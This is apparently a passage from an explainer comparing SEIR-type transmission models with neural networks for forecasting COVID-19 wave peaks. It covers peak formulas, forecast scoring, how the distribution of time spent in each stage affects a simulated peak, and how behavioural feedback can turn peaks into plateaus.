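# Forecasting COVID-19 epidemic peaks: how SEIR-type models and neural networks compare

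## SEIR models, neural forecasts and what counts as a peak

Epidemic forecasting uses data on an outbreak so far to predict how it will develop. Infections tend to come in waves that rise to a maximum and then subside. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals and governments wanted to know in advance when each wave would reach its maximum, how high that would be, and how long infections would stay common afterwards. Forecasters had two broad methods, which *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), calls "dynamic transmission models" and "statistical models". Transmission models simulate a simplified version of how a disease spreads, while statistical models extend trends in past data. The SEIR model is a standard transmission model. Neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers tuned on examples, belong with the statistical models.

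### The SEIR equations

An SEIR model divides a population into four groups: susceptible people (S), who can catch the disease; exposed people (E), who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people (I); and removed people (R), who have recovered or died. Each letter stands for a share of the population, so the four add up to 1. In the notation of Heng and Althaus (2020), in *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves*, the daily flows between groups are:

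- dS/dt = −βSI
- dE/dt = βSI − σE
- dI/dt = σE − γI
- dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. People leave the exposed state at the latent rate σ and the infectious state at the recovery rate γ, so on average they spend 1/σ days exposed and 1/γ days infectious. Multiplying β by the infectious period gives R0 = β/γ, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. With β at 0.5 per day and an infectious period of five days, R0 is 2.5.

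The reason for a peak shows up on adding the equations for E and I. The movement from exposed to infectious cancels, which leaves

d(E + I)/dt = (βS − γ)I.

Infections therefore grow as long as βS is larger than γ, which means S is above 1/R0. Yoshida (2023), in *Existence of exact solution of the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) epidemic model*, proves that E + I rises until S reaches this level and then falls. At an R0 of 2.5, the level is 40%. An infectious person still meets as many people as before, but only 40% of them can catch the disease, so each case leads to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 new case.

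Infections can also peak because β falls. If people cut their contacts by more than 60% when R0 is 2.5, βS drops below γ and infections start to decline even though almost everyone is still susceptible. Such a peak can be any height, and growth resumes if contacts recover.

### Peak height

With β constant, the height of the peak follows from R0 alone. Dividing the equation for E + I by the equation for S removes both time and σ:

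d(E + I)/dS = −1 + 1/(R0·S)

At the start S is close to 1 and E + I close to 0, so integrating gives

E + I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R0.

Putting in S = 1/R0 gives the largest share of the population that is exposed or infectious at one time:

**1 − 1/R0 − ln(R0)/R0**

The share of the population exposed or infectious at the peak is about 15% for an R0 of 2, 23% for 2.5 and 30% for 3. In a city of a million people, this is 153,000, 233,000 or 300,000 people. Raising R0 from 2 to 2.5 raises the peak by about half. Yoshida's worked example has 1,000 people, an R0 of 3 and 50 people already exposed or infectious. With rates per day, the number exposed or infectious peaks after about 32 days at 318 people, slightly above 30% because some people were already infected at the start.

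Nobody knows R0 that precisely early in an outbreak. One can estimate it from the growth rate Λ with the relation R0 = (1 + Λ/σ)(1 + Λ/γ), which Heng and Althaus give for SEIR models. Suppose people spend an average of three days exposed and four days infectious. If infections double every five days, R0 is 2.2 and the peak is 19%. If they double every four days, R0 is 2.6 and the peak is 24%. A few weeks of noisy counts may not be enough to distinguish these growth rates, yet the resulting peaks differ by about 57,000 people in the city of a million.

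The formula covers exposed and infectious people together. Several works give the same expression for infectious people alone. *Dynamics of multi-stage infections on networks* (2015), for example, does so for the SIR model, which has no exposed stage. In an SEIR model, the infectious share peaks when people enter and leave the infectious stage at the same rate, so that σE = γI. With the three and four days above, there are then three exposed people for every four infectious ones, and at an R0 of 2.5 the infectious share gets no higher than about 13%. These results also assume that stage durations follow an exponential distribution, which is convenient but unrealistic.

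### What a neural forecast takes in and gives out

A neural network takes a window of past counts, say the last 14 days of reported cases, sometimes with other data such as people's movements, and outputs a number for each of the next several days. Unlike an SEIR model, it has no S, β or threshold. It computes its output through a long series of multiplications and simple non-linear steps, whose weights start out more or less random.

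To set the weights, the training program takes a window of past data, forecasts the days that followed, compares the forecast with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times for all the windows in the training data. To get a range, developers have the network produce several quantiles for each day (the outcome should fall below the 10% quantile, for instance, one time in ten) and train it with an error measure that penalises misses on one side more than on the other.

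The forecast peak is the highest point in the output. A seven-day forecast can show a turning point only if it falls within those seven days. To look further ahead, forecasters can train the network on a longer horizon or feed its outputs back in as data, though errors build up with the second method. An SEIR model with constant β and an R0 above 1 must eventually peak because infections deplete the pool of susceptible people, but a plain neural network has no mechanism that forces its output to turn down.

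### Which curve is peaking?

Peak timing is the date on which a quantity reaches its maximum within a wave, and peak height is its value on that date. Post-peak persistence is how long, and at what level, infections continue after the peak, and it has no single agreed measure. *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) counts the weeks in which new cases exceed a threshold, which shows how long a hospital will be under strain. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2023) uses the date on which deaths or hospitalizations first drop below 40% of their peak.

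Persistence matters because many of a wave's infections occur after its peak. In the constant-β model with an R0 of 2.5, 60% of the population has caught the disease by the time E + I peaks and 89% by the end, so a third of all infections occur after the peak. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) gives a related result, that the removed share at the peak of infections can never exceed 1/e, or about 37%, however large R0 is.

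With real data, researchers have to decide whether a peak occurred at all. Dautel and colleagues counted a wave of deaths in a US state only if the seven-day average went above 50 a day and was below half its maximum both before and after. They then fitted a smooth curve to the noisy daily counts and treated the true peak date as uncertain. The summer 2020 waves in Florida, Georgia and Texas passed this test but never fell to 40% of their peaks, so they had no recovery date. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, say that peaks are harder to define for an emerging disease than for a seasonal one, and suggest using the maximum weekly count within a moving window.

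The answer also depends on whether one counts new infections or current infections. In the SIR model, again with an R0 of 2.5, new infections per day peak when about 60% of people are still susceptible. The number of people currently infected keeps rising until the susceptible share falls to 40%, by which time new infections have dropped by a fifth from their peak. Neither peak is directly visible. Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) point out in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics* that surveillance records new cases more naturally than the number of people currently infected, but with delays and gaps.

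| Quantity | Peak timing | Peak height | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections per day | Earliest | Depends on β, S and I together | Starts to fall first |
| People currently infected | Later, because infections last for days | New infections added up over the length of an infection | Falls once recoveries outnumber new infections |
| Reported cases per day | Usually after new infections, by the delay to testing and reporting | Only the reported share of infections | Follows changes in testing as well as in infections |
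| Hospital patients | After the peak in admissions, because patients stay for days | Depends on severity and length of stay | Slow to fall when stays are long |
| Deaths per day | Usually well after infections | A small share of infections, larger among older people | Spread out, because time to death varies |

Studies use different rows of this table. Dautel and colleagues left out cases because the true counts were so uncertain. CDC now collects forecasts of hospital admissions and emergency visits. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored forecasts of deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. They note that deaths may be easier to predict than cases or hospitalizations because deaths lag. A 20% error in forecasting deaths therefore doesn't show the same skill as a 20% error in forecasting cases.

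### Baselines and scores

The simplest check on a forecast is whether it is more accurate than a no-change baseline, which repeats the latest observed value. One baseline in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* always predicts last week's number of cases or deaths. Cramer and colleagues add a range around that number, based on past week-to-week changes in the counts. A no-change baseline can never predict a turning point, but it is hard to beat one week ahead at the top of a smooth wave, where the curve is nearly flat.

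For single-number forecasts, percentage error is the size of the miss divided by the observed value. If a model forecasts a peak of 1,500 patients and the actual peak is 1,000, the error is 50%. Forecasts that are too low can miss by at most 100%, while the error has no limit for forecasts that are too high. Root mean squared error, one of the scores in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), is the square root of the average squared miss, so large errors on a few days near a peak can dominate it.

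Forecasts given as ranges need other measures. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. A forecaster can get high coverage by making every range very wide, so the interval score penalizes width too. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The width adds 20 and the miss of 10 adds 4 × 10, for a total of 60. If it had been a 95% interval, each unit of the miss would have added 40 instead of 4.

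The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several such intervals with the forecast median m. For K intervals and an outcome y, it is

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. Lower is better. For a forecast that is a single number, the WIS is just the absolute error. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, describes it as the de facto standard in the field. WIS is in the units of the data, so large places and high waves produce large scores, and researchers usually report it relative to a baseline. A relative WIS of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

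The weighted interval score (WIS) rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome, even when they are overconfident. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. The wide forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The forecast centred on 80 does better on WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better). This ranking seems right for a hospital planning beds, since the forecast centred on 80 would have led to slightly more preparation.

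None of these scores directly measures how well a forecast predicts a peak, a point Dautel and colleagues stress about WIS and average errors. If weekly admissions run 40, 70, 100, 70, 40, a forecast with exactly the right shape but one week late (20, 40, 70, 100, 70) is off by an average of 28 admissions a week. A flat forecast of 65 every week is off by only 19, though it has no peak. Peak dates can be scored separately, but the date error is undefined when a model predicts no peak, as happened in all four summer waves for one of the models that Dautel and colleagues tested.

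### Fits, held-out tests and real-time forecasts

The value of a good score depends on what the forecaster knew at the time. In a retrospective fit, researchers choose the model's parameters using data from the whole wave, including the peak. An SEIR model with an adjustable β can fit most single-peaked curves this way, and so can a large enough neural network. A close retrospective fit is therefore weak evidence that either could have predicted the peak.

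A held-out test hides part of the data from the model. Tabataba and colleagues give the algorithm the counts up to week k, have it forecast the rest of the season, compare the forecast with the hidden weeks, then move k forward and repeat. This is much more demanding, but hindsight can still affect the result. The researchers may know how the wave ended when they pick the model or the cut-off date, and their early counts often include later corrections. Splitting the days at random is worse, because the network then trains on days that come after the ones it has to predict.

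A real-time forecast is recorded before the outcome occurs. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub has collected such forecasts since April 2020. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 3,555 submissions. Teams submitted or changed 230 of these more than a day after the deadline, and in each case attested that they were fixing a coding error and had used no later data. The researchers scored the forecasts against death counts as they stood in November 2021, because health authorities revise their figures.

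Forecasting in real time is harder than fitting a model retrospectively, partly because the data available at the time may not show whether an outbreak has already peaked. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* gives an example from the refugee camps of Bangladesh. The model's forecast for 12 December 2017 put the peak in one camp a week ahead, at 303 cases in a day. The outbreak had peaked two days before the forecast, with 94 cases in that camp, but the data available at the time could not show it.

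Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, ask researchers to state whether a forecast was prospective, real-time or retrospective, how they validated it, and, where possible, how it compares with a simple benchmark. They also distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from scenarios, which describe what would happen under given conditions, such as no lockdown. This distinction is less clear in practice. The Forecast Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues found that most models made particular assumptions about both.

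## How the time spent in each stage changes a simulated peak

The SEIR equations have people leave each stage at a constant rate. With a recovery rate of 0.2 per day, about 18% of infectious people recover within a day, however long they have already been infectious. The infectious period averages five days and follows an exponential distribution, so 18% of people are infectious for less than a day, 37% for more than five days and 5% for more than fifteen. In a model that moves in daily steps, people have a constant daily probability of leaving each stage, and durations follow a geometric distribution, which has much the same shape. *Discrete epidemic models with arbitrarily distributed disease stages* describes this lack of memory as biologically unrealistic for most infectious diseases. In reality, few people recover on the first day, and most recover around the average time.

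Assuming constant exit rates introduces no error in some calculations. Suppose that 1,000 people become infectious every day and the number currently infectious is steady. If they stay infectious for an average of five days, 5,000 people are infectious at any time, however much individual durations vary. *Calculation of R0 for Age-of-Infection Models* (Yang and Brauer, 2008) found that without treatment, R0 also depends only on the average time in each stage, so a model with constant exit rates still gives the right threshold for an epidemic to grow.

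An epidemic wave is never at equilibrium, however. While infections are rising, most infected people caught the disease recently, so how fast infections rise depends on how soon these people start to infect others and how many recover early. After the peak, how fast infections fall depends on how many people stay infectious for much longer than average. Both speeds depend on the whole distribution of stage durations, so a model can have the right equilibrium and still get the rise and fall wrong.

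### One cohort in two models

In the April 2020 preprint *Dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics*, Alastair Grant, an environmental scientist at the University of East Anglia, tried to measure this error for COVID-19. Grant (2020) compared a standard SEIR model run in daily steps with a version that tracks how many days each person has spent in a stage. Grant took the average durations, 7 days exposed and 10.25 days infectious, from an SEIR model of Wuhan by Fang, Nie and Penny (2020), in *Transmission dynamics of the COVID-19 outbreak and effectiveness of government interventions*.

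Grant first switched off transmission and followed 1,000 newly exposed people through each model. In the fixed-duration version, all of them become infectious on day 8. Three quarters are infectious for 10 days and the rest for 11, so everyone has recovered by day 19. In the SEIR model, the first people become infectious on day 2 and the first recoveries come on day 3. The number of infectious people peaks on day 9, when 44% are still exposed, 32% are infectious and 24% have recovered. An appreciable number are still infectious after day 40.

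Grant then simulated a full epidemic in a city of 10 million, starting from one exposed person. Each infectious person met ten people a day and had a 10% chance of infecting each susceptible one, so β was 1 per day. The SEIR model peaked on day 104 with 22.8% of the population infectious, and the fixed-duration model peaked on day 97 with 63.5%. By day 120, the fixed-duration model had 69 infectious people left, while the SEIR model had just over a million and took until day 220 to fall to 69.

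Grant concluded that SEIR models underestimate the peak by a factor of three and overestimate the length of the epidemic by a factor of two. A University of East Anglia press release repeated the factor of three and Grant's warning that the implications for government policy were unclear.

### Checking the factor of three

Grant's SEIR results do not match the durations given in the preprint. If people spend an average of 7 days exposed, one seventh of those still exposed leave each day. Day 9 is eight daily steps after day 1, so the share still exposed by then should be (6/7)⁸, or 29%. The preprint has 44%, which an average of 10.25 days would give, since (1 − 1/10.25)⁸ = 0.44.

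The infectious share has the same problem. If a is the daily probability of leaving the exposed stage and b the daily probability of recovering, the share of the cohort that is infectious after n steps is

a·[(1 − b)ⁿ − (1 − a)ⁿ] / (a − b).

With a = 1/7 and b = 1/10.25, 47% of people are infectious after eight steps. Swapping the two durations gives 32%, the figure in the preprint. The recovered share is 24% either way, because it depends only on the total time spent in the two stages. All three of Grant's SEIR percentages therefore fit a model in which people spend 10.25 days exposed and 7 days infectious. The fixed-duration results, however, fit the stated durations.

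The code that Grant printed in the supplement assigns the durations to the correct stages, so it would not produce the printed results. Running the same equations for the whole epidemic, with one exposed person on day 1, confirms this. With the durations swapped, the equations reproduce the peak of 22.8% on day 104 and leave about 1.1 million people infectious on day 120. With the stated durations, the peak is 38% on day 82.

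| | SEIR, as printed | SEIR, recalculated with the stated durations | Fixed durations, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days exposed | 10.25 (inferred) | 7 | 7 |
| Average days infectious | 7 (inferred) | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| R0 | 7 | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Peak infectious share | 22.8% | 38% | 63.5% |
| Day of peak | 104 | 82 | 97 |
| Infectious on day 120 | Just over 1 million | About 220,000 | 69 |
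| Day when 69 are left | 220 | About 200 | 120 |

The fixed-duration peak is therefore about 1.7 times the SEIR peak, not three times. The exchange inflated the gap because it shortened the infectious period in only one of the models. That model had an R0 of 7 while the other had 10.25, so Grant was comparing models that differed in R0 as well as in distribution. In the preprint, the SEIR epidemic also peaks a week after the fixed-duration one, but with the stated durations it peaks about two weeks before.

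No correction seems to have appeared. The medRxiv page for Grant's preprint shows no correction or comments, and the university's record, last modified in June 2026, still has only the draft.

Grant's point about the long tail holds up better. Once almost nobody is left to infect, the number of infectious people can fall no faster than the slowest stage empties. A stage that lasts 10.25 days on average loses just under 10% of its people a day, so the number in it halves about every 6.8 days. It makes little difference whether the slow stage is exposed or infectious. The SEIR model takes 116 days to fall from its peak to 69 infectious people in the preprint, and about 118 with the stated durations. If each stage instead lasts a fixed time, nobody stays infected for more than 18 days, and the epidemic ends soon after the last infections.

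An R0 of about 10 is far too high for Wuhan in early 2020. Fang and colleagues cite a range of 2.2 to 3.6 for SARS, the related disease that spread in 2003. Their model also reduced contacts as the government tightened its controls, while Grant held contacts constant. The Fang model, fitted to data up to the end of February, put the peak in existing confirmed cases at 59,769 on 15 February, close to the 58,016 recorded two days later. Grant's peaks of several million people are useful only for comparing the two models.

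### Dividing a stage into steps

Real stage durations lie somewhere between exponential and fixed, and a simple way to model this is to split a stage into a chain of sub-stages. For example, an infectious period with an average of five days can be divided into four sub-stages averaging 1.25 days each, which people pass through in turn before they recover. Each sub-stage still has a constant exit rate, so the model remains a set of ordinary differential equations, with a few more equations than before. The total infectious time follows an Erlang distribution. With four sub-stages, only about 1% of people recover within a day, compared with 18% in the standard model, and 0.2% are still infectious after fifteen days, compared with 5%.

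In general, n sub-stages with an exit rate of nγ each give an average of 1/γ and a variance of 1/(nγ²), as Krylova and Earn (2013), in *Effects of the infectious period distribution on predicted transitions*, set out. One sub-stage is the standard model, and a very large number approaches a fixed duration. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, collected estimates for four diseases:

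| Disease | Average latent period | Sub-stages | Average infectious period | Sub-stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 8 days | About 20 | 5 days | About 20 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 3.5 days | 13 | 4.3 days | 17 |
| SARS | 5.4 days | 2 | 5–6 days | 3 |
| Smallpox | 14 days | 40 | 8.6 days | 4 |

Fixed durations are a good approximation for measles but a poor one for SARS. A latent period with two sub-stages and an average of 5.4 days has a standard deviation of 3.8 days. If COVID-19 resembles SARS in this respect, Grant's fixed durations overcorrect, and the gap between the SEIR peak and a realistic peak would be smaller than 1.7 even at Grant's R0.

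Wearing and colleagues found a large effect in a simpler case, comparing SIR models with an R0 of 5 and an average infectious period of one week. The epidemic with an exponentially distributed infectious period took off much more slowly, lasted almost twice as long and peaked about 56% as high as the one with a nearly constant period. For an R0 of 5, the peak formula puts 48% of the population infectious at once in the exponential case, which implies about 85% in the other.

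*Impact of the infectious period on epidemics* proves this result in general. The less the infectious period varies around a given average, the more people are expected to have caught the disease by any given time. Variation in the latent period, by contrast, speeds up early growth. Some people start infecting others much sooner than average, and in a fast-growing epidemic these early infections more than make up for the late ones. With the stated durations, the epidemic in Grant's SEIR model initially grows by about 26% a day, compared with 22% when the durations are fixed, because the effect of the seven-day latent period outweighs that of the infectious period. Using realistic distributions for the time spent in both stages can therefore make the peak earlier or later, as Grant also noted.

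### Equal R0 or equal growth rate?

All the comparisons so far gave the two models the same R0, or were meant to. But early in an outbreak, forecasters estimate R0 from the growth rate r, so changing the stage durations also changes the R0 they put into the model.

For exponential stages the relation is R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ), the one that Heng and Althaus give with Λ in place of r. For m exposed and n infectious sub-stages, Wearing and colleagues give

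R0 = r·(1 + r/(σm))ᵐ / (γ·[1 − (1 + r/(γn))⁻ⁿ]).

As m and n grow, this approaches the result for fixed durations:

R0 = (r/γ)·exp(r/σ) / (1 − exp(−r/γ)).

An epidemic that grows at 0.2 per day doubles every three and a half days. If people spend an average of three days exposed and five infectious, this growth rate implies an R0 of 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 when the time in each stage is exponentially distributed, and 1 × 1.82/0.63 = 2.9 when it is the same for everyone. Dividing the exposed stage into two sub-stages and the infectious stage into three, as estimated for SARS, also gives 2.9.

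Fixed stages give a lower R0 here because they shorten the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Someone who is infectious for exactly five days infects others on average 2.5 days after becoming infectious, or 5.5 days after catching the disease. With exponentially distributed periods, people who stay infectious for a long time cause a large share of infections, many of them late, which raises the average interval to eight days. With a longer interval, each case has to infect more people to produce the same growth.

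At faster growth the result reverses, and exponential stages give the lower R0. With the same averages of three and five days, both versions give an R0 of about 4.75 when r is 0.3 per day. At 0.4 per day, exponential stages give 6.6 and fixed stages 7.7. The abstract of Wearing and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad in stating that exponential latent and infectious periods always lead to an underestimate of R0. Their formula gives an overestimate for slower epidemics, and the body of the paper limits the claim to high growth rates.

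The effect on the peak depends on which quantity the modeller holds constant. In the example with three and five days, an SEIR model with an R0 of 3.2 has about 20% of the population infectious at its peak. With stages of fixed length and the same R0, the peak is about 30%. If the fixed-length model instead matches the SEIR model's growth rate, its R0 is 2.9 and its peak is about 26%. Matching the growth rate therefore removes roughly 40% of the difference, but the SEIR peak is still about a fifth too low. A forecaster who fits the model to early case counts faces this smaller error, while one who takes R0 from another outbreak, or from separate studies of contacts and infectiousness, faces the full error. Grant drew a similar distinction, warning that SEIR models fitted to case data may give parameter estimates that are too pessimistic.

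Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, prove that for a given growth rate r and average generation interval T, R0 is highest when every interval has the same length, when it equals exp(rT). In the 1918 influenza pandemic, the median growth rate in 45 US cities was 0.2 per day. With an average interval of 2.85 days from a study of Japanese households, the SIR relation gives an R0 of 1.57, the SEIR relation 1.65 and the observed spread of intervals 1.73, just below the upper limit of 1.77. These differences are small because influenza has a short generation interval, so the epidemic grows little within one generation and the shape of the interval distribution has little effect on R0.

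Krylova and Earn reached a similar conclusion about long-run patterns by modelling measles in New York City from 1928 to 1972, when the disease moved between yearly, two-yearly and irregular cycles. Lloyd had earlier found that SIR models need much weaker seasonal changes in contact to produce two-yearly cycles when infectious periods vary less between people. Krylova and Earn also found that the distribution of time spent in each stage had strong effects in the SIR model when they held the average infectious period constant. The effects were weaker in the SEIR model when they held the average latent and infectious periods constant. When they instead held the average generation interval constant, the two models behaved almost identically whatever the shape of the distributions. Their study concerns recurring epidemics of an established disease and did not measure the height of a single wave,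 but it suggests that modellers should match the generation interval before attributing differences to the shape of the distributions.

Models that fit an epidemic curve about equally well can still give very different estimates of R0. Wearing and colleagues fitted several models to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. Judged by eye, the best SIR model and the best SEIR model, which had two sub-stages in each infected stage, followed the daily cases about equally well, but the estimates of R0 were 3.74 for the SIR model and 35.9 for the SEIR model. Wearing and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the small population. The SEIR estimate also changed a lot with the number of days in the fit, while the SIR estimate was the same whether the fit stopped at the peak or continued past it.

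The distribution of time spent in each stage matters more when a model includes isolation. If infectious periods are exponentially distributed, isolating people after a short delay prevents much of their transmission, because it cuts off the few very long infections that cause so much of it. With realistic periods, there are fewer long infections, so more of the transmission happens before people are isolated. Wearing and colleagues found that exponential models therefore exaggerate the effect of isolation and quarantine. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* finds that exponential stages and simplified timing of symptoms also lead to severe overestimates of this effect for COVID-19 variants. This is another reason a forecast that assumes isolation can put the peak too low, even if its R0 is right.

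### Models with memory in France

Several French groups built COVID-19 models that track how long people have been infected. Mathematicians call such models non-Markovian because the next step depends on the past as well as on the current number of people in each stage. Forien, Pang and Pardoux (2021), in *Estimating the state of the COVID-19 epidemic in France*, allowed almost any joint distribution of exposed and infectious periods and applied their model to the epidemic from March to December 2020. Sofonea, Reyné and colleagues (2021), in *Memory is key in capturing COVID-19 epidemiological dynamics*, built a model that advances in daily steps, originally to follow the number of intensive care beds in use during the first French wave. They concluded that memory was essential for capturing the short-term course of the epidemic.

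Forecasts for France from COVIDici, the regional version of the second model, appeared on a public website for most of 2021. Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*. The model divides people by age and vaccination status and records the number of days since they entered each stage. Their infectiousness on each day is based on observed intervals between linked cases, so the model does not need exponential stages. A separate transmission factor, which stays constant for a period and then changes, accounts for the effects of lockdowns, behaviour and new variants. The team estimated the model's parameters from daily admissions to critical care and projected the number of beds in use, assuming that recent transmission would continue.

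Massey and colleagues later scored 38 weekly forecasts made in real time between 30 January and 2 December 2021 for metropolitan France and its 13 regions. The team ran three baselines afterwards for comparison. One assumed no change, one predicted bed numbers from their values over the previous 21 days, and one combined two standard methods for extending a trend.

Two weeks ahead, COVIDici had a lower median error than the no-change baseline in only 4 of the 14 areas, at 90% confidence, and the combined trend method beat COVIDici in 5. Four weeks ahead, no baseline beat COVIDici in any area, and it beat at least one of them in 7. Over two weeks, recent bed numbers are a good guide, and COVIDici was at a disadvantage because people reach hospital nearly two weeks after infection. The advantage at four weeks is modest, but one would expect a transmission model to help at that range because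 many of the patients have not yet been infected when the forecast is made.

COVIDici's ranges were much too narrow because they reflected uncertainty about the model's average bed numbers but not the additional variation in actual bed numbers. As a result, at least one baseline had a better median weighted interval score in 10 of the 14 areas. Realistic stage durations could not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the team calculated the ranges.

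COVIDici made large errors at the turning points of the waves and was more accurate when waves were falling than when they were rising. The combined trend method also overshot badly. In early September 2021, its four-week forecast for metropolitan France was more than double the actual number of patients. Median errors barely reflect accuracy in the few weeks around a peak, so Massey and colleagues also checked whether each method could predict that bed use would exceed a given threshold. At four weeks, COVIDici missed fewer of these overloads than the no-change and 21-day baselines at most thresholds, and did about as well as the combined trend method. The 21-day method had relatively good average scores but failed to predict overloads.

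None of the baselines was an SEIR model with exponential stages, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of simulating transmission. COVIDici's forecasts also assumed that transmission would continue as before, and including memory could not correct for that. When hospitals were filling up, the French government imposed restrictions and people changed their behaviour, which could end a wave early or hold it on a plateau. The forecasts then showed what would have happened without these changes, which Massey and colleagues give as one reason for COVIDici's large errors at the peaks.

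## Why SEIR forecasts missed real peaks and plateaus

If transmission stays constant and R0 is 2.6, an epidemic peaks only once about 62% of the population has been infected. In 2020, waves usually peaked long before that. The Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, situation report update at 20 April 2020 18.00* (2020) recorded 181,228 cases the day after Italy's active infections peaked. In *Analysis and forecast of COVID-19 spreading in China, Italy and France*, Fanelli and Piazza (2020) estimated that official counts included between 10% and 20% of infections. That implies 0.9 to 1.8 million people had been infected, or 1.5% to 3% of a population of 60 million. Nearly everyone was still susceptible, so the wave must have peaked because people had much less contact with each other. Immunity mattered more in later waves, after vaccination and repeated infection.

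An SEIR model with a constant transmission rate (β) leaves out changes in people's behaviour. If modellers fit it before those changes happen, the peak it forecasts will usually be too late and far too high.

### How caution can turn a peak into a plateau

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled what happens if people become more cautious when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall. They took the SEIR equations and divided the transmission rate by

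1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ,

where δ is the number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which people halve their transmission, and k sets how sharply they react around that number. While few people are immune, each case leads to R0 divided by this expression. Infections stop growing when the result is 1, which happens when daily deaths reach

δ = δc·(R0 − 1)^(1/k).

In one example, a disease with an R0 of 3 spreads through a population of 10 million and kills 1% of those infected. People halve transmission when deaths reach 50 a day. With k at 2, deaths level off at about 71 a day, or 7,100 new infections a day. If deaths rise above this level, people become more cautious and infections fall, and if deaths drop below it, people relax and infections rise again.

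Daily deaths fall very slowly as immunity builds up. After roughly ten months, when 20% of the population has caught the disease, there are still 59 deaths a day. On a curve this flat, the peak date means little because random variation in the daily counts can determine which day is the highest.

Weitz and colleagues also ran versions in which people who die first spend an average of 7 to 28 days in hospital, and this delay turned the plateau into waves. Deaths then reflect infections from weeks earlier, so people keep meeting when infections are already high and stay cautious after infections have fallen. Longer delays produce larger waves. If people also respond to the total number of deaths so far, which can never fall, infections drop quickly after the peak. The same SEIR equations can therefore produce a plateau, repeated waves or a steep decline, depending on what people react to and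 how long they remember it.

Weitz and colleagues compared the model with deaths in 17 US states up to June 2020. Deaths generally fell much more slowly than they had risen. The curves were flattest in Minnesota and North Carolina and had the clearest peaks in Indiana and Maryland. But Google's mobility data did not fit the simple version of the model, in which people are most cautious when deaths peak. In most states, movement began to increase before deaths peaked; Washington and New York were the exceptions.

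The team reproduced this pattern by adding fatigue, which brings movement back towards normal as deaths accumulate, and a lasting fall in the risk per contact, for example from mask-wearing. They present this as a proof of concept, and other explanations are possible. Cases peak before deaths, so people who follow case counts might also relax before deaths peak.

A plateau may have causes other than people reacting to deaths. In *A Very Flat Peak*, Ansumali and Prakash (May 2020) noted that the United States had stayed at about 30,000 new cases a day for more than a month and the United Kingdom at about 5,000, while Spain had a plateau of about three weeks. They attribute these plateaus to people who spread the virus before or without developing symptoms, and propose small changes to SEIR models to include them.

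Silent spread could slow a decline, but on its own it would produce a long plateau only by coincidence. If rates are constant and few people are immune, infections settle into exponential growth or decline, however many of them are silent. A long plateau requires each case to lead to almost exactly one new case for weeks. Behavioural feedback explains why that number would settle near one. Some of the flatness may also come from changes in testing.

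A standard SEIRD model, which counts deaths separately, can produce only one clear peak. Menda, Laird and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 outbreaks with reactive SEIRD models*, let the transmission rate depend on the date and on the current share of people infected. They fitted one such model to several US counties at once, and it reproduced both single-peak and multi-peak epidemics, including in counties left out of the fit. Because transmission could also vary with the date, the good fit does not show how much of the variation in transmission was a response to infections.

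An early and influential US model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which was not an SEIR model, also missed plateaus. It fitted a symmetric curve to deaths, so if the peak was two weeks away, it predicted that deaths would be back at their current level in four weeks and falling fast.

### Similar fits, different peaks

Modellers could in principle allow for falling contact by estimating it from the latest case counts. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, explain why this works badly before the peak. They added a confined group to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Infected people recover or die at a combined rate r + μ. As long as few people are immune, infections grow at the rate

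β·[p + q·e^(−(p+q)t)]/(p + q) − (r + μ),

where t is the number of days since confinement began. The fraction is the share of people not in confinement. It starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q), so growth slows down whatever the values of p and q. Infections peak only if growth eventually becomes negative, which requires βp/(p + q) to be smaller than r + μ. Otherwise confinement merely slows the epidemic, which goes on growing until immunity stops it.

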